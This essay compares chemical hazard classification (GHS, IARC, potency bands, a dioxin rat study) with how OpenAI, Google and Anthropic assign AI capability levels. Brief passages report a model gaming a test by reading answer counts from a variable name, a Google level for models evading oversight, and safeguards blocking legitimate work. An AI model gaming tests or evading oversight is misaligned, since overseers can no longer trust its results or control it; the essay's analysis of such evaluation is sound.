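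They think level 1 was defensible in the 1970s, when toxicologists knew little about how chemicals cause cancer and couldn't rule out harm at any dose. They consider it scientifically justified only where no harmless exposure can be identified, and they argue that many carcinogens do have a threshold. For example, some cause tumours only by repeatedly damaging tissue, so a dose too low to damage the tissue shouldn't cause tumours.

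Thresholds seem to me beside the main point, though.

Even if no carcinogen has a threshold below which it is harmless, some can cause far more tumours than others at the same dose, so they wouldn't all be equally hazardous.

The strongest part of the case is how widely carcinogens differ in potency. According to European Union guidance quoted by Doe and colleagues, the doses that cause tumours in animals vary by a factor of up to a billion (10⁹), and it is reasonable to assume similar variation in humans. Within a single category, Doe and colleagues give a range of up to ten million (10⁷). Schoeny (2019), a member of the group, put the range at 10⁸ in *Chemical Carcinogenicity Revisited 2*. The oral cut-offs for acute toxicity run only from 5 to 5,000 mg/kg, a factor of a thousand, and the GHS divides that range into categories with four boundaries.

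The same ten people had made the case more bluntly five years earlier, in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded* (Boobis, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). They point out that IARC puts processed meat in the same group as sulfur mustard, the blistering agent in mustard gas, and ask whether people should avoid processed meat completely or enjoy mustard gas in moderation. The comparison is effective but slightly unfair, because the main reason to avoid mustard gas is that it burns skin, eyes and lungs, and the GHS has separate classes for those hazards.

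The argument about crowding in the top category is more serious. Long-term rodent studies use the highest dose the animals can tolerate, and about half of the chemicals tested this way increased tumours. Boobis and colleagues expect people to stop respecting a top category that keeps filling up with substances that pose little practical danger, and then to take less care with the really dangerous ones.

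One of the ten authors, Douglas Wolf, worked for the pesticide maker Syngenta when both papers appeared. The others worked at universities or as consultants, and several had retired from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Wolf and Cohen had served on IARC panels or committees. The 2021 paper had no specific funding. Pesticide makers have an interest in the outcome because a cancer category can lead to a ban in Europe. But the widest range of potency comes from EU guidance, so accepting it doesn't require trusting the authors.

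### The reply from IARC's defenders

Dana Loomis and colleagues at IARC answered the 2016 paper in a letter, which the Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques* summarises. They accuse the critics of confusing the scientific question of what causes cancer with the political question of what to do about it. They argue that identifying a hazard is the first step, and that other bodies can estimate potency and risk afterwards. They also object that the critics largely left out studies of people, which reflect real exposures rather than the extreme doses used in rodent tests. They call the demand for a full risk assessment before anyone acts "a political stance, not a scientific one".

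The critics replied that IARC's process encourages regulators to skip the later steps. They accepted that identifying hazards may be useful for poorly tested chemicals and lifestyle factors, but not for products that have plenty of data and already need a regulator's approval. The Food Packaging Forum notes that the critics didn't say who would decide when a chemical has enough data.

IARC has written that finding a cancer hazard should trigger some action to protect health, either directly or through a risk assessment.

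Other defenders question the critics' motives or their confidence in risk assessment. Infante, in *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests*, attributes the attacks, particularly those after the evaluations of glyphosate and of red and processed meat, to parties with economic interests. The campaign group ChemSec, whose case appears in the Food Packaging Forum's *Hazard based management of chemicals*, argues that a risk assessment's result depends on its data, and that calls for more data can delay a decision. It wants to keep acting on hazard alone for the worst chemicals and the most vulnerable people.

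These replies justify leaving out exposure better than they justify leaving out potency. A classifier often can't know the exposure, but potency is a property of the chemical, and the GHS already grades poisons by potency without considering exposure. Loomis and colleagues are right that potency can be estimated in a later step, but that doesn't explain why the label should never include the estimate.

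The critics would replace grades of evidence with bands of potency. Those bands make sense for chemicals that researchers have shown to cause cancer, but they give no guidance on the invented dye B, which has only two small, flawed rat studies behind it. Dye B would look extremely potent on evidence that may be worthless, and the label would hide that doubt, much as the present scheme hides the dose. Reporting potency and strength of evidence separately would avoid both problems but would make the label more complicated.

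### How Europe brings potency back

The European Union already reports potency in one place, its concentration limits for mixtures. In 1999 an expert working group advising the European Commission found that the general limit of 0.1% didn't suit every carcinogen. The limit was possibly too lenient for very potent carcinogens such as dimethyl sulfate, or for impurities such as the dioxin TCDD, and it could overstate the hazard of products containing weak carcinogens.

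The group set specific limits using a measure called the T25. This is the daily dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that gives 25% of the animals tumours at a particular site over a normal lifespan, after subtracting the tumours they would have had anyway. Doe and colleagues report that a T25 below 1 means high potency, 1 to 100 medium and above 100 low. The group chose these boundaries so that most carcinogens in a large database of animal studies fell in the middle band.

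Varnol gives tumours to half of all rats at 40 mg/kg a day. If the response rises in a straight line with dose and untreated rats never get these tumours, a quarter of the rats would have them at 20 mg/kg a day. Varnol's T25 is therefore 20 mg/kg a day, which is medium potency. The preservative that is a thousand times more potent would have a T25 of 0.02 mg/kg a day, which is high potency.

Classifiers can then move a chemical up a band if it damages DNA, or down if the tumours it causes have doubtful relevance to humans. The more potent the carcinogen, the lower the concentration at which a product containing it needs a cancer label. A stain with 0.05% of the more potent preservative could therefore need a label, even though it would not need one under the general limit.

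Doe and colleagues call the T25 bands a "ready-made solution" and want the European Union to use them to define the categories themselves. For now the bands affect only mixtures, so the two pure preservatives would still have the same label. A similar system for reproductive toxicity uses the dose that increases an effect by 10%.

The tenth edition of the United Nations' GHS acknowledges that carcinogens vary greatly in potency and that it may be important to account for this, but it leaves the methods to future work. It refers readers to a workshop held in 1995.

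The current edition, the eleventh, came out on 12 September 2025, according to Trace One's *The eleventh revision of GHS has been published*. The United Nations' list of main changes includes clearer criteria for aerosols, guidance on classifying skin allergens without animal tests and a new category for substances that contribute to global warming. The list does not include changes to acute toxicity or carcinogenicity. The sub-committee planned to work on the criteria for mutations in sperm and egg cells, another of the classes that Doe and colleagues criticise. But a shortage of money at the United Nations delayed the meeting on those criteria, moving it from December 2025 to July 2026, The Compliance Center reported.

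## How AI developers define and assign capability levels

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each compare a model's test results with their own written descriptions of dangerous abilities. Unlike the table of cut-offs for poisons, these descriptions usually contain no numbers. They sort the descriptions by domain, so a model can reach a threshold in cybersecurity and fall well short of one in biology.

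### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research, which OpenAI calls self-improvement. An ability qualifies only if testers can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021.

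Nuclear weapons are on a secondary list that has no levels, because nobody can fully study their development without access to classified information. Even a very dangerous ability can therefore be missing from the levels because it is hard to test. IARC similarly reviews only agents with enough studies to assess.

A model reaches High if its abilities would significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm. It reaches Critical if they bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a model can reach High by being able to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach Critical by being able to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

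Categories 1 and 2 for poisons differ only in the lethal dose, whereas OpenAI's general definitions separate Critical from High by whether a model makes new kinds of attack possible. A model that made familiar attacks a hundred times more common, without making any new kind possible, would still be High, even if it did more damage than a Critical model.

The previous version of the framework also had Low and Medium levels. OpenAI dropped them because they played no part in its decisions, so a model below High now has no level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that another revision was under way. OpenAI's documents from September still use the 2025 definition of Critical for cybersecurity.

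### From test scores to a level

Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI's testers aim to match what a determined attacker could get from the model. They use its most capable settings, the best available software tools and a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI still treats the measured capability as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the model.

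Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has reached the level, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research, such as trials with outside experts. If the model has reached the level, the group assesses the safeguards and recommends whether to release it. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

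The group considers the scores but doesn't base its judgement on them alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, shows where some of the numbers come from. One biology test has 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures that aren't available online. Twelve experts with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. With twelve people, two or three scores determine where that percentile falls. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer.

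Other tests have no human score to compare with. In one, the model predicts how mutations change the activity of a well-studied human protein. OpenAI found it difficult to set a threshold for this task. After internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, it settled on 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Astra scored 0.40.

Tests can also stop being useful. OpenAI retired the ones it had used to assess High capability in cybersecurity because recent models scored too close to full marks. It retired a biology test partly because early versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test software. Astra scored 100% on one public cybersecurity benchmark, but OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered.

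To assign Astra's cybersecurity level, OpenAI combined benchmarks with expert assessments, some of them by an outside company, Irregular. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that the company first thought Astra might meet the Critical threshold and later concluded that it did. OpenAI had no formula for combining the results, nor anything like IARC's table of permitted combinations.

OpenAI launched two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives their levels:

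| Domain | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High | High |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

A model has a separate level in each domain, much as a chemical can be in Category 3 for acute toxicity and Category 1A for carcinogenicity.

### Google's Critical and Tracked Capability Levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses Critical Capability Levels. To define one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. A model with those abilities may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards.

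Google has five Critical Capability Levels. Three concern misuse, for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and two concern AI research. Google numbers all five "level 1" and has no level 2, so each is a single threshold with no higher grades. Google calls the manipulation level exploratory. OpenAI has no equivalent to it, because it decided in 2025 that persuasion didn't meet its criteria.

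Google defines its misuse levels largely by consequences. A model reaches the cyberattack level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Assessors can't observe expected harm in a test, so they have to estimate who would use the model for an attack, how often, and how much difference it would make. OpenAI's thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, which testers can at least try to observe.

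In April 2026 Google added two Tracked Capability Levels, for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. One covers help with smaller chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out the details of its own situation. A model reaches this second level when Google "cannot rule out" that it would use those abilities to significantly undermine human control.

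The scale otherwise grades hazard, but the words "cannot rule out" make this level depend on the strength of the evidence too. A model might reach the level because it is very good at evading oversight or because the tests are too weak to show that it isn't.

A model might improve enough between assessments to cross a Critical Capability Level unnoticed, so Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to flag a model that may reach the level before the next assessment. Google can base these thresholds on test results, expert opinion and other information. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the level and plans a response. If the model is far from the level and the risk is acceptable, Google may adjust the threshold.

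Revising an alert threshold is reasonable if the first one was too cautious, but it lets the company change the threshold after a model has reached it. A chemical supplier can't change the 300 mg/kg cut-off when a substance has an inconvenient LD50. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### How AI Safety Levels changed their meaning

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after biosafety levels, the four sets of precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as chess programs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of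 catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited extent. Each level also came with safeguards, so "ASL-3" could mean either a class of models or a set of precautions.

In biosafety, microbes are classified into risk groups, while biosafety levels describe laboratories and depend on both the microbe and the work planned there. Anthropic made a similar separation in October 2024. From then on, capability thresholds described what models could do, and AI Safety Levels (ASLs) referred only to the safeguards.

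Anthropic has observed that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might become useful to a weapons maker long before it could replace a researcher, or the other way round. If either ability is enough for ASL-3, you can't tell from the label which one the model has. Separate thresholds also made it easier to change one domain at a time. Anthropic (2026) records that in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split its threshold for AI research in two.

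Anthropic changed the policy again in February 2026, this time rewriting it completely. Earlier versions tried to list the safeguards that future models would need. The new one relies on written arguments that the risks are acceptable, and Anthropic publishes Risk Reports covering all its deployed models, along with a roadmap of safety goals. An argument can suit a model better than a list written years before the model existed, but it is harder for outsiders to check because they have to judge the reasoning rather than tick off items.

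By May 2026 the policy had been through eight versions, four of them in that year, while IARC kept its 2006 preamble for thirteen years. Frequent revision makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but a model's position can then change because the developer rewrote a threshold. The May version, for instance, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

### What counts as automating AI research

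All three companies have quite detailed definitions of their thresholds for AI that does AI research. They worry that progress could become too fast for people to oversee.

| Developer | Threshold | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Help as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
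| Google | ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Have been used to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google | ML R&D automation level 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost |
| Anthropic | AI R&D threshold, as clarified in April 2026 | Double the rate of progress in AI capabilities compared with 2018–2024 |

A model that gave every researcher an excellent assistant but sped up overall progress by only 10% would reach OpenAI's High level. It would fall well short of Anthropic's threshold and probably of both of Google's. Chemical exporters faced a similar problem before the GHS, when different countries could classify the same substance differently.

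Anthropic's definition has changed several times. In March 2025 it was split into two thresholds, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Short tests don't capture this ability well, because a junior researcher's job includes noticing odd results, asking colleagues for help and keeping a project going for months. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

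Under the rewritten policy two weeks later, a model would cross the threshold if it compressed two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress itself or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant AI progress.

Doubling researchers' productivity can fall far short of doubling the rate of progress. Suppose a project takes twelve months, of which researchers spend six working and six waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. An AI that doubles the researchers' productivity cuts their work to three months, so the project takes nine months and progress is a third faster. To double the rate of progress without shortening the wait for chips, the AI would have to do all six months of the researchers' work instantly. The same model could therefore be over the threshold if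 it means doubling productivity, but far below it if it means doubling the rate of progress.

Even with the wording settled, somebody has to estimate how fast progress would have been without the AI. This is difficult because more chips and more staff also speed up progress, and there is no otherwise identical company working without AI to compare with. According to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. That sounds like more help than one assistant per researcher, but the ratio alone doesn't show how much of the work was as good as a mid-career engineer's, or how much of it the researchers would otherwise have bothered to do.

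Google allows itself to use evidence from its own research, as well as tests, to judge whether a model can speed up AI research. With misuse, it has to assume that outsiders may try harder than its testers to bring out a model's abilities. It doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself to speed up AI research, so its own experience is a fair guide. The drawback is that its acceleration level applies only once a model "has been used" to speed up progress, somewhat like classifying a chemical as toxic only after it has poisoned people.

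### Why a benchmark score is not an LD50

An LD50 is a dose with a unit, so a poison with an LD50 of 50 mg/kg kills at a tenth of the dose of one at 500 mg/kg. Toxicologists measure death, which is the harm the category covers. They still have to extrapolate from rats to people, but the outcome is the same in both.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that AI has no comparable measure. A benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks, ranks models roughly. A model that scores higher than another on a coding benchmark is probably better at coding. But someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. Getting from a score to what people care about takes two steps, first from the score to the ability tested and then from that ability to what people care about. A ranking can hold even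 if both relationships are loose, but a claim about how much better one model is requires both to be very tight.

Lewis compares this with football. A stopwatch measures running speed well, and faster players are better, other things being equal. But the great Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times faster than an ordinary professional, and nobody can derive a unit of football ability from sprint times.

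More elaborate measures have the same problem. The research organisation Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. If α is 1, a model scores 27% when its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal and 88% when its capability is two units above. Going from 27% to 50% therefore counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two.

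Those units come from the choice of curve. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. Lewis thinks this has little effect on the broad trend and worries more about the benchmarks. People design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so a steady rise in the index could partly reflect how people design new tests.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person. Hours are a real unit of time, but Lewis doubts that they are a unit of capability. If they were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all previous progress in AI.

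Capability levels require only a ranking of models and cut-offs between the levels. The GHS discards most of the information in an LD50 when it puts everything from 50 to 300 mg/kg in one category. The boundary at 300 mg/kg is a convention, but anyone can see what it means for a person who swallows the substance. A developer could group benchmark scores in the same way, but it would have trouble choosing the cut-offs, because nobody knows how much more harm a model could do if it scored 0.60 rather than 0.40 at predicting the activity of a protein.

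Thresholds for AI research refer to a rate of progress, so they need a scale that does more than rank capabilities. Suppose the longest task that the best model can finish grows from 1 hour to 2, then 4, then 8 in successive years. The yearly gain in hours is 1, then 2, then 4, so this scale would show the doubled rate of progress that Anthropic's threshold refers to. If progress is measured in doublings instead, the rate stays at one per year and there is no acceleration. Counting years of progress helps only a little, since somebody must still decide how much improvement amounts to two years' worth.

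On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed safety standards that all developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to help show when a model had reached a threshold. A shared number would at least let people compare models from different companies. But Lewis had already likened text prediction to reaction time in humans, which is related to intelligence but doesn't rise in step with it. Perplexity also doesn't show which harmful things a model can do, so it couldn't replace the separate thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

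### Who assigns the level

Each developer assigns the levels of its own models. Google describes an internal system of legal, compliance and safety reviews and may involve outside experts or governments. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic also needs the trust's approval for the reviewers it selects.

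Outsiders test some models before release. The non-profit SecureBio had less than three weeks between receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivering its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological capabilities compared with earlier models, but found that an early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The testing improved the product, but SecureBio did not decide the model's capability level.

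OpenAI has also begun to bring in assessors who work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors examine how well OpenAI's models are aligned, safeguarded and monitored, but the company decides the capability level. IARC also has rules on conflicts of interest, but its outside experts choose the carcinogen group themselves.

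Chemical suppliers, like AI developers, usually classify their own products, but a rival or a regulator can buy the chemical, repeat the test and apply the same published cut-offs. An outsider checking an AI model's level can buy access to the released version, but its safeguards hide some of the model's abilities. Unless the developer has published the weights, only the developer can provide a version without the safeguards, as OpenAI did for SecureBio.

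## What each scheme does when the evidence is inconclusive

IARC and the AI companies treat uncertainty in nearly opposite ways. IARC keeps a little-studied agent in Group 3 until someone finds evidence that it causes cancer, whereas the companies often assign a model the higher level when its test results are inconclusive.

### Opposite defaults

Group 3 is the default in IARC's scheme. IARC says this classification often means that an agent's potential to cause cancer is unknown and that there are significant gaps in research, so it isn't a finding of safety.

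The GHS is somewhere in between. Once a chemical has caused tumours in two species of animal, the GHS presumes that it can cause cancer in people, even if some doubt remains about whether those tumours are relevant to humans.

IARC and the AI companies both talk about what they can "rule out", but IARC applies the phrase to innocent explanations and the companies apply it to dangerous abilities. If an IARC working group can't rule out chance, bias or confounding as the reason for extra cancers among workers, it usually keeps the agent out of Group 1, the highest group. If an AI company can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, it assigns the higher level.

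More research can therefore move an agent out of Group 3 into a higher group, while better tests can lower an AI level that was set as a precaution. In the extreme case, a company whose tests were too poor to rule anything out would have to put every model at the top level. In practice, companies have taken precautions only after some results made them suspicious.

### From Claude Opus 4 to Astra

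In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards without having decided whether the model needed them. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before.

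Anthropic had already decided to protect its next top model early, partly to be ready and partly to get practice. It ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4 safeguards and kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. The precaution also had fairly small drawbacks. The main new safeguard was a set of AI classifiers that screen requests and answers, at first only for biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to block legitimate requests only in a narrow range of traffic and to need a moderate amount of extra computing.

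Nine months later the question about biology was still open. In February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large trial of real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

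The ambiguity also undermined Anthropic's hope that, when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic found that it had a weak case for asking them to act while it was uncertain itself.

In July 2026 OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares them with the indicative thresholds for High capability in biology:

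| What the test covers | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.5% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 43.5% |
| Practical knowledge that people rarely write down | 80% | 84.1% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.0% |

Three of the four scores were above the threshold, but OpenAI suspected the last two tests were saturated, meaning that models had become too good for the tests to separate them. The older GPT-5.5 had scored higher on both. OpenAI concluded that the new models should be "precautionarily treated as High" and noted that further laboratory studies might change this.

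To test whether it could rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI had Sol search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software over several days. Sol found promising leads and built parts of attacks, but never a complete attack that worked. OpenAI counted this as evidence against Critical and applied the conclusion to Terra and Luna too, because they were weaker on related tests. OpenAI is therefore willing to rule out a level when a serious attempt fails, even though it believes its tests show only the minimum a model can do.

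On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of preliminary tests and some expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, added protection for the model's weights and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

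On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In the meantime, OpenAI had built a new benchmark from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws, because Astra might have memorized the flaws in the older one. Astra did much better than Sol on the new benchmark and, in the process, found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and had experts supervise it without contributing any ideas. After 29 hours Astra broke into a browser, but the experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours it also found a way to take control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI released Astra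 on 3 September and repeated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was Critical.

The evidence was mixed. Outside testers at Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But they saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's results may differ from those of OpenAI's experts partly because only the experts gave the model access to the public internet.

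One way to meet the Critical threshold is to develop working attacks, without human help, on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes its own successes in detail for one browser and one operating system, so somebody had to judge that these could stand for many, which seems fair. In biology, Astra was above the threshold on the same three of four tests as GPT-5.6, and OpenAI again treated Astra as High as a precaution.

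### Rat livers and borderline cases

Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. The philosopher Carl Hempel, who introduced the term inductive risk in 1965, argued that setting a sensible standard for accepting a hypothesis requires deciding how bad it would be to accept a false one or reject a true one.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists face the same problem long before they accept or reject anything. Her main example is a study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave female rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours in their livers. Robert Squire examined the slides again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a team of seven pathologists did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. These are the numbers of rats in which each reading found liver tumours:

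| Daily dose (billionths of a gram per kg) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

All three readings of the same slides found that dioxin led to a statistically significant increase in liver tumours in these rats at the two higher doses. The size of the increase differed between readings. At the middle dose, the tumour rate was 35 percentage points above that of the undosed rats in the 1980 reading, but only 16 points above it in the 1990 reading.

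Pathologists had adopted new categories for liver abnormalities by 1990, which may explain some of the difference. But even with these categories, the seven experts couldn't agree on every slide, so they voted. Some slides were borderline. If pathologists call every borderline growth harmless, they will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Calling them all cancerous will make dioxin look worse than it is, and industry may pay for unnecessary controls. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 reading.

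Hiding which rats received which dose didn't work here because the higher doses had also visibly damaged the livers, and most of the borderline cases came from those rats. The pathologists could therefore foresee which way their mistakes would push the result. Douglas argues that they had to take the consequences of those mistakes into account. Her example doesn't show that they did, or that this is why the counts differ.

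A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas puts the cost of a two-year study of only 200 rats at about $3 million. With 50 rats at each dose, researchers can't detect a chemical that gives tumours to one extra rat in a hundred, which is a good reason not to treat a Group 3 classification as evidence that a chemical is safe.

OpenAI also had a borderline result. Astra refused many of the questions in the test of practical biological knowledge, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. The threshold was 80%, and Astra scored 63% if refusals count as wrong answers and 90% if they count as right.

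OpenAI counts refusals as right answers to get a cautious upper limit on a model's capability. Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests for High, but would have been above it on only two if OpenAI had counted refusals as wrong. The cautious choice makes sense if an attacker might get around the refusals, but it assumes that underestimating capability would be worse than overestimating it.

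### How likely is likely enough?

The costs of the two mistakes give a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a model really has the dangerous ability. F is the cost of a false alarm, in which a company assigns the higher level to a model without the ability. M is the cost of a miss, in which it assigns the lower level to a model that has it. The expected cost of assigning the higher level is (1 − *p*)F, and the expected cost of assigning the lower level is *p*M. The higher level is the cheaper choice when

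(1 − *p*)F < *p*M

which rearranges to

*p* > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, M equals F and the cut-off is 50%, so the company should assign whichever level is more likely to be right. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is F ÷ 100F, or 1%, so the company should assign the higher level even if it is 95% sure that the model lacks the ability. A company that wants to be 90% sure before it assigns the higher level is acting as if a false alarm were nine times as bad as a miss.

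Missing a dangerous ability doesn't always lead to a disaster, so M has to account for the chance that nothing happens. Suppose a false alarm would cost $1 billion in delays and blocked work, while a miss would bring a one-in-five chance of an attack costing $495 billion. Then M is $99 billion and the cut-off is 1%. If other defences reduced the chance of the attack to one in 500, M would fall to $0.99 billion and the cut-off would rise to just over 50%.

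Nobody has published real values of F and M for Astra, but some of the harms of a false alarm are clear. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. It also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

False alarms impose a greater burden at higher levels. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. Anthropic found the ASL-3 safeguards manageable but warns that one company may not be able to put those for higher levels in place alone. Acting on a small probability makes sense at these levels only if the harm from a missed danger is also greater.

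The company bears much of the loss from a false alarm, while a miss would mostly hurt other people. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore set the cut-off too high. Douglas describes a similar split for dioxin, where too much regulation costs industry money and too little harms public health.

Read literally, "cannot rule out" covers any probability above zero. Tests show only the minimum a model can do, so on that reading no company could ever rule out a capability. Companies must therefore be using some higher cut-off, but the phrase doesn't specify it, and one company might have 1% in mind and another 20%. Assessors don't always need a precise probability, though. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, assessors who can't decide between 5% and 40% should assign the higher level either way.

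A company can also provisionally assign the higher level while it keeps testing. A false alarm then does less harm, because a few weeks of extra precautions are less of a burden than a permanent restriction. This worked well with Astra in cybersecurity, where better evidence arrived within a month, but in biology a provisional level can last a long time. OpenAI wrote in July that laboratory studies might change its conclusion about GPT-5.6, and it wrote the same about Astra in September.

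The rule is much harder to apply to IARC, because IARC doesn't decide what happens after it assigns a group. The same group might lead to a ban in one country and no action in another, so F and M have no single value. It makes sense for IARC to report how strong the evidence is and let each government weigh the consequences, but a government could make the mistake of taking Group 3 to mean that cancer is unlikely.

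### Should costs affect a scientific finding?

Many people will object that whether a model can break into a browser is a question of fact, and that the consequences of being wrong don't change the answer. The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin made this kind of objection to weighing the consequences of error in science. They thought that was a job for the people who use the science, and McMullin held that such value judgements were not part of a scientist's work.

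If a pathologist counts doubtful growths as tumours to be safe and a regulator then adds a safety margin, they apply the same caution twice, and the regulator may not realise it. This could happen with Astra's biology level, where OpenAI first counted refusals as correct answers and then treated the combined results as High out of caution.

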